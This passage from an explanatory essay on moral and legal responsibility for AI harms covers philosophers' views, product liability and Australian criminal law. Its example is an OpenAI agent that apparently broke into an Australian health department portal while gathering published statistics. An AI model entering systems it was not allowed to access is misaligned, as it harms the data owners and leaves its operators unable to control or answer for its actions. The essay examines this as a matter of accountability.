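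| Behdadi and Munthe | A participant in some responsibility practices, if including it would do good | Should answer for the model if this leads to safer ones | Should answer to Australia if this prevents a repeat |

The views differ much more about whether the agent is responsible than about whether the company is. Tollon's account leaves the most room for a machine to be responsible when its makers are not, but even it gives no reason to excuse OpenAI if the company could have foreseen and prevented the breach. Treating the agent as responsible would also have added little in practice, because it could not have flown to Sydney, promised to warn other governments or paid for a review of old test runs, as OpenAI could.

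The case would be harder if the operator had been a customer, such as a small research firm that rented the agent from OpenAI and asked it the same question about skin medicines. The firm could say it had asked for published statistics and had no way to know that the agent would break into a portal. OpenAI could say it had not set the task and was not watching. Each might be partly right, and each would know things the other needed to prevent the breach. Even then, the obvious remedy would be to decide in advance who must test, monitor and report, as Champagne and Tonkens propose for weapons, rather than to hold the agent responsible.

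### Legal liability

No major legal system treats an AI system as a person that can be sued or convicted, so courts look for a human or a company to hold responsible. A victim may be able to sue a developer or operator for negligence, or a manufacturer for selling a defective product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. Under the directive, courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a manufacturer can't escape liability just by pointing out that the product has changed since. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care.

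A responsibility gap is more likely in criminal law, which usually requires a guilty state of mind. Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing, prosecutors would struggle to prove either. Australian law can also attribute a guilty state of mind to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but such a culture would be difficult to prove for something so new.

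Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an Australian Federal Police statement that the force had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. On 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory safety and security standards and an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. A review it had commissioned suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop this. British law already takes this approach to bribery, so a company can be guilty if its staff pay bribes and it lacked adequate procedures to stop them.

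Such an offence would close the legal gap because prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter the portal, only that the company had done too little to prevent it. That failure seems close to what morally matters in the case, and a court could judge it without deciding whether the agent had intentions. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

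A parliamentary committee later made 46 recommendations for regulating AI. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that none of them changes the law by itself. One would stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of certain mandatory reports about unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, and a company that expected to be penalised on the basis of its own report would have a reason to search its old test runs less carefully. A legal system may therefore have to give up some deserved punishment to get an honest explanation.

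Legal liability and moral blame can therefore exist without each other. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that no reasonable engineer could have found, while OpenAI's decision to wait four weeks before telling Australia was blameworthy, as Kwon admitted, whether or not it was illegal. Legislators could also make a machine a legal person without taking a view on its mind. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it could let manufacturers avoid liability, and the Commission did not adopt it. If it had, an insured robot that was not a moral agent could have owed compensation to someone it injured.
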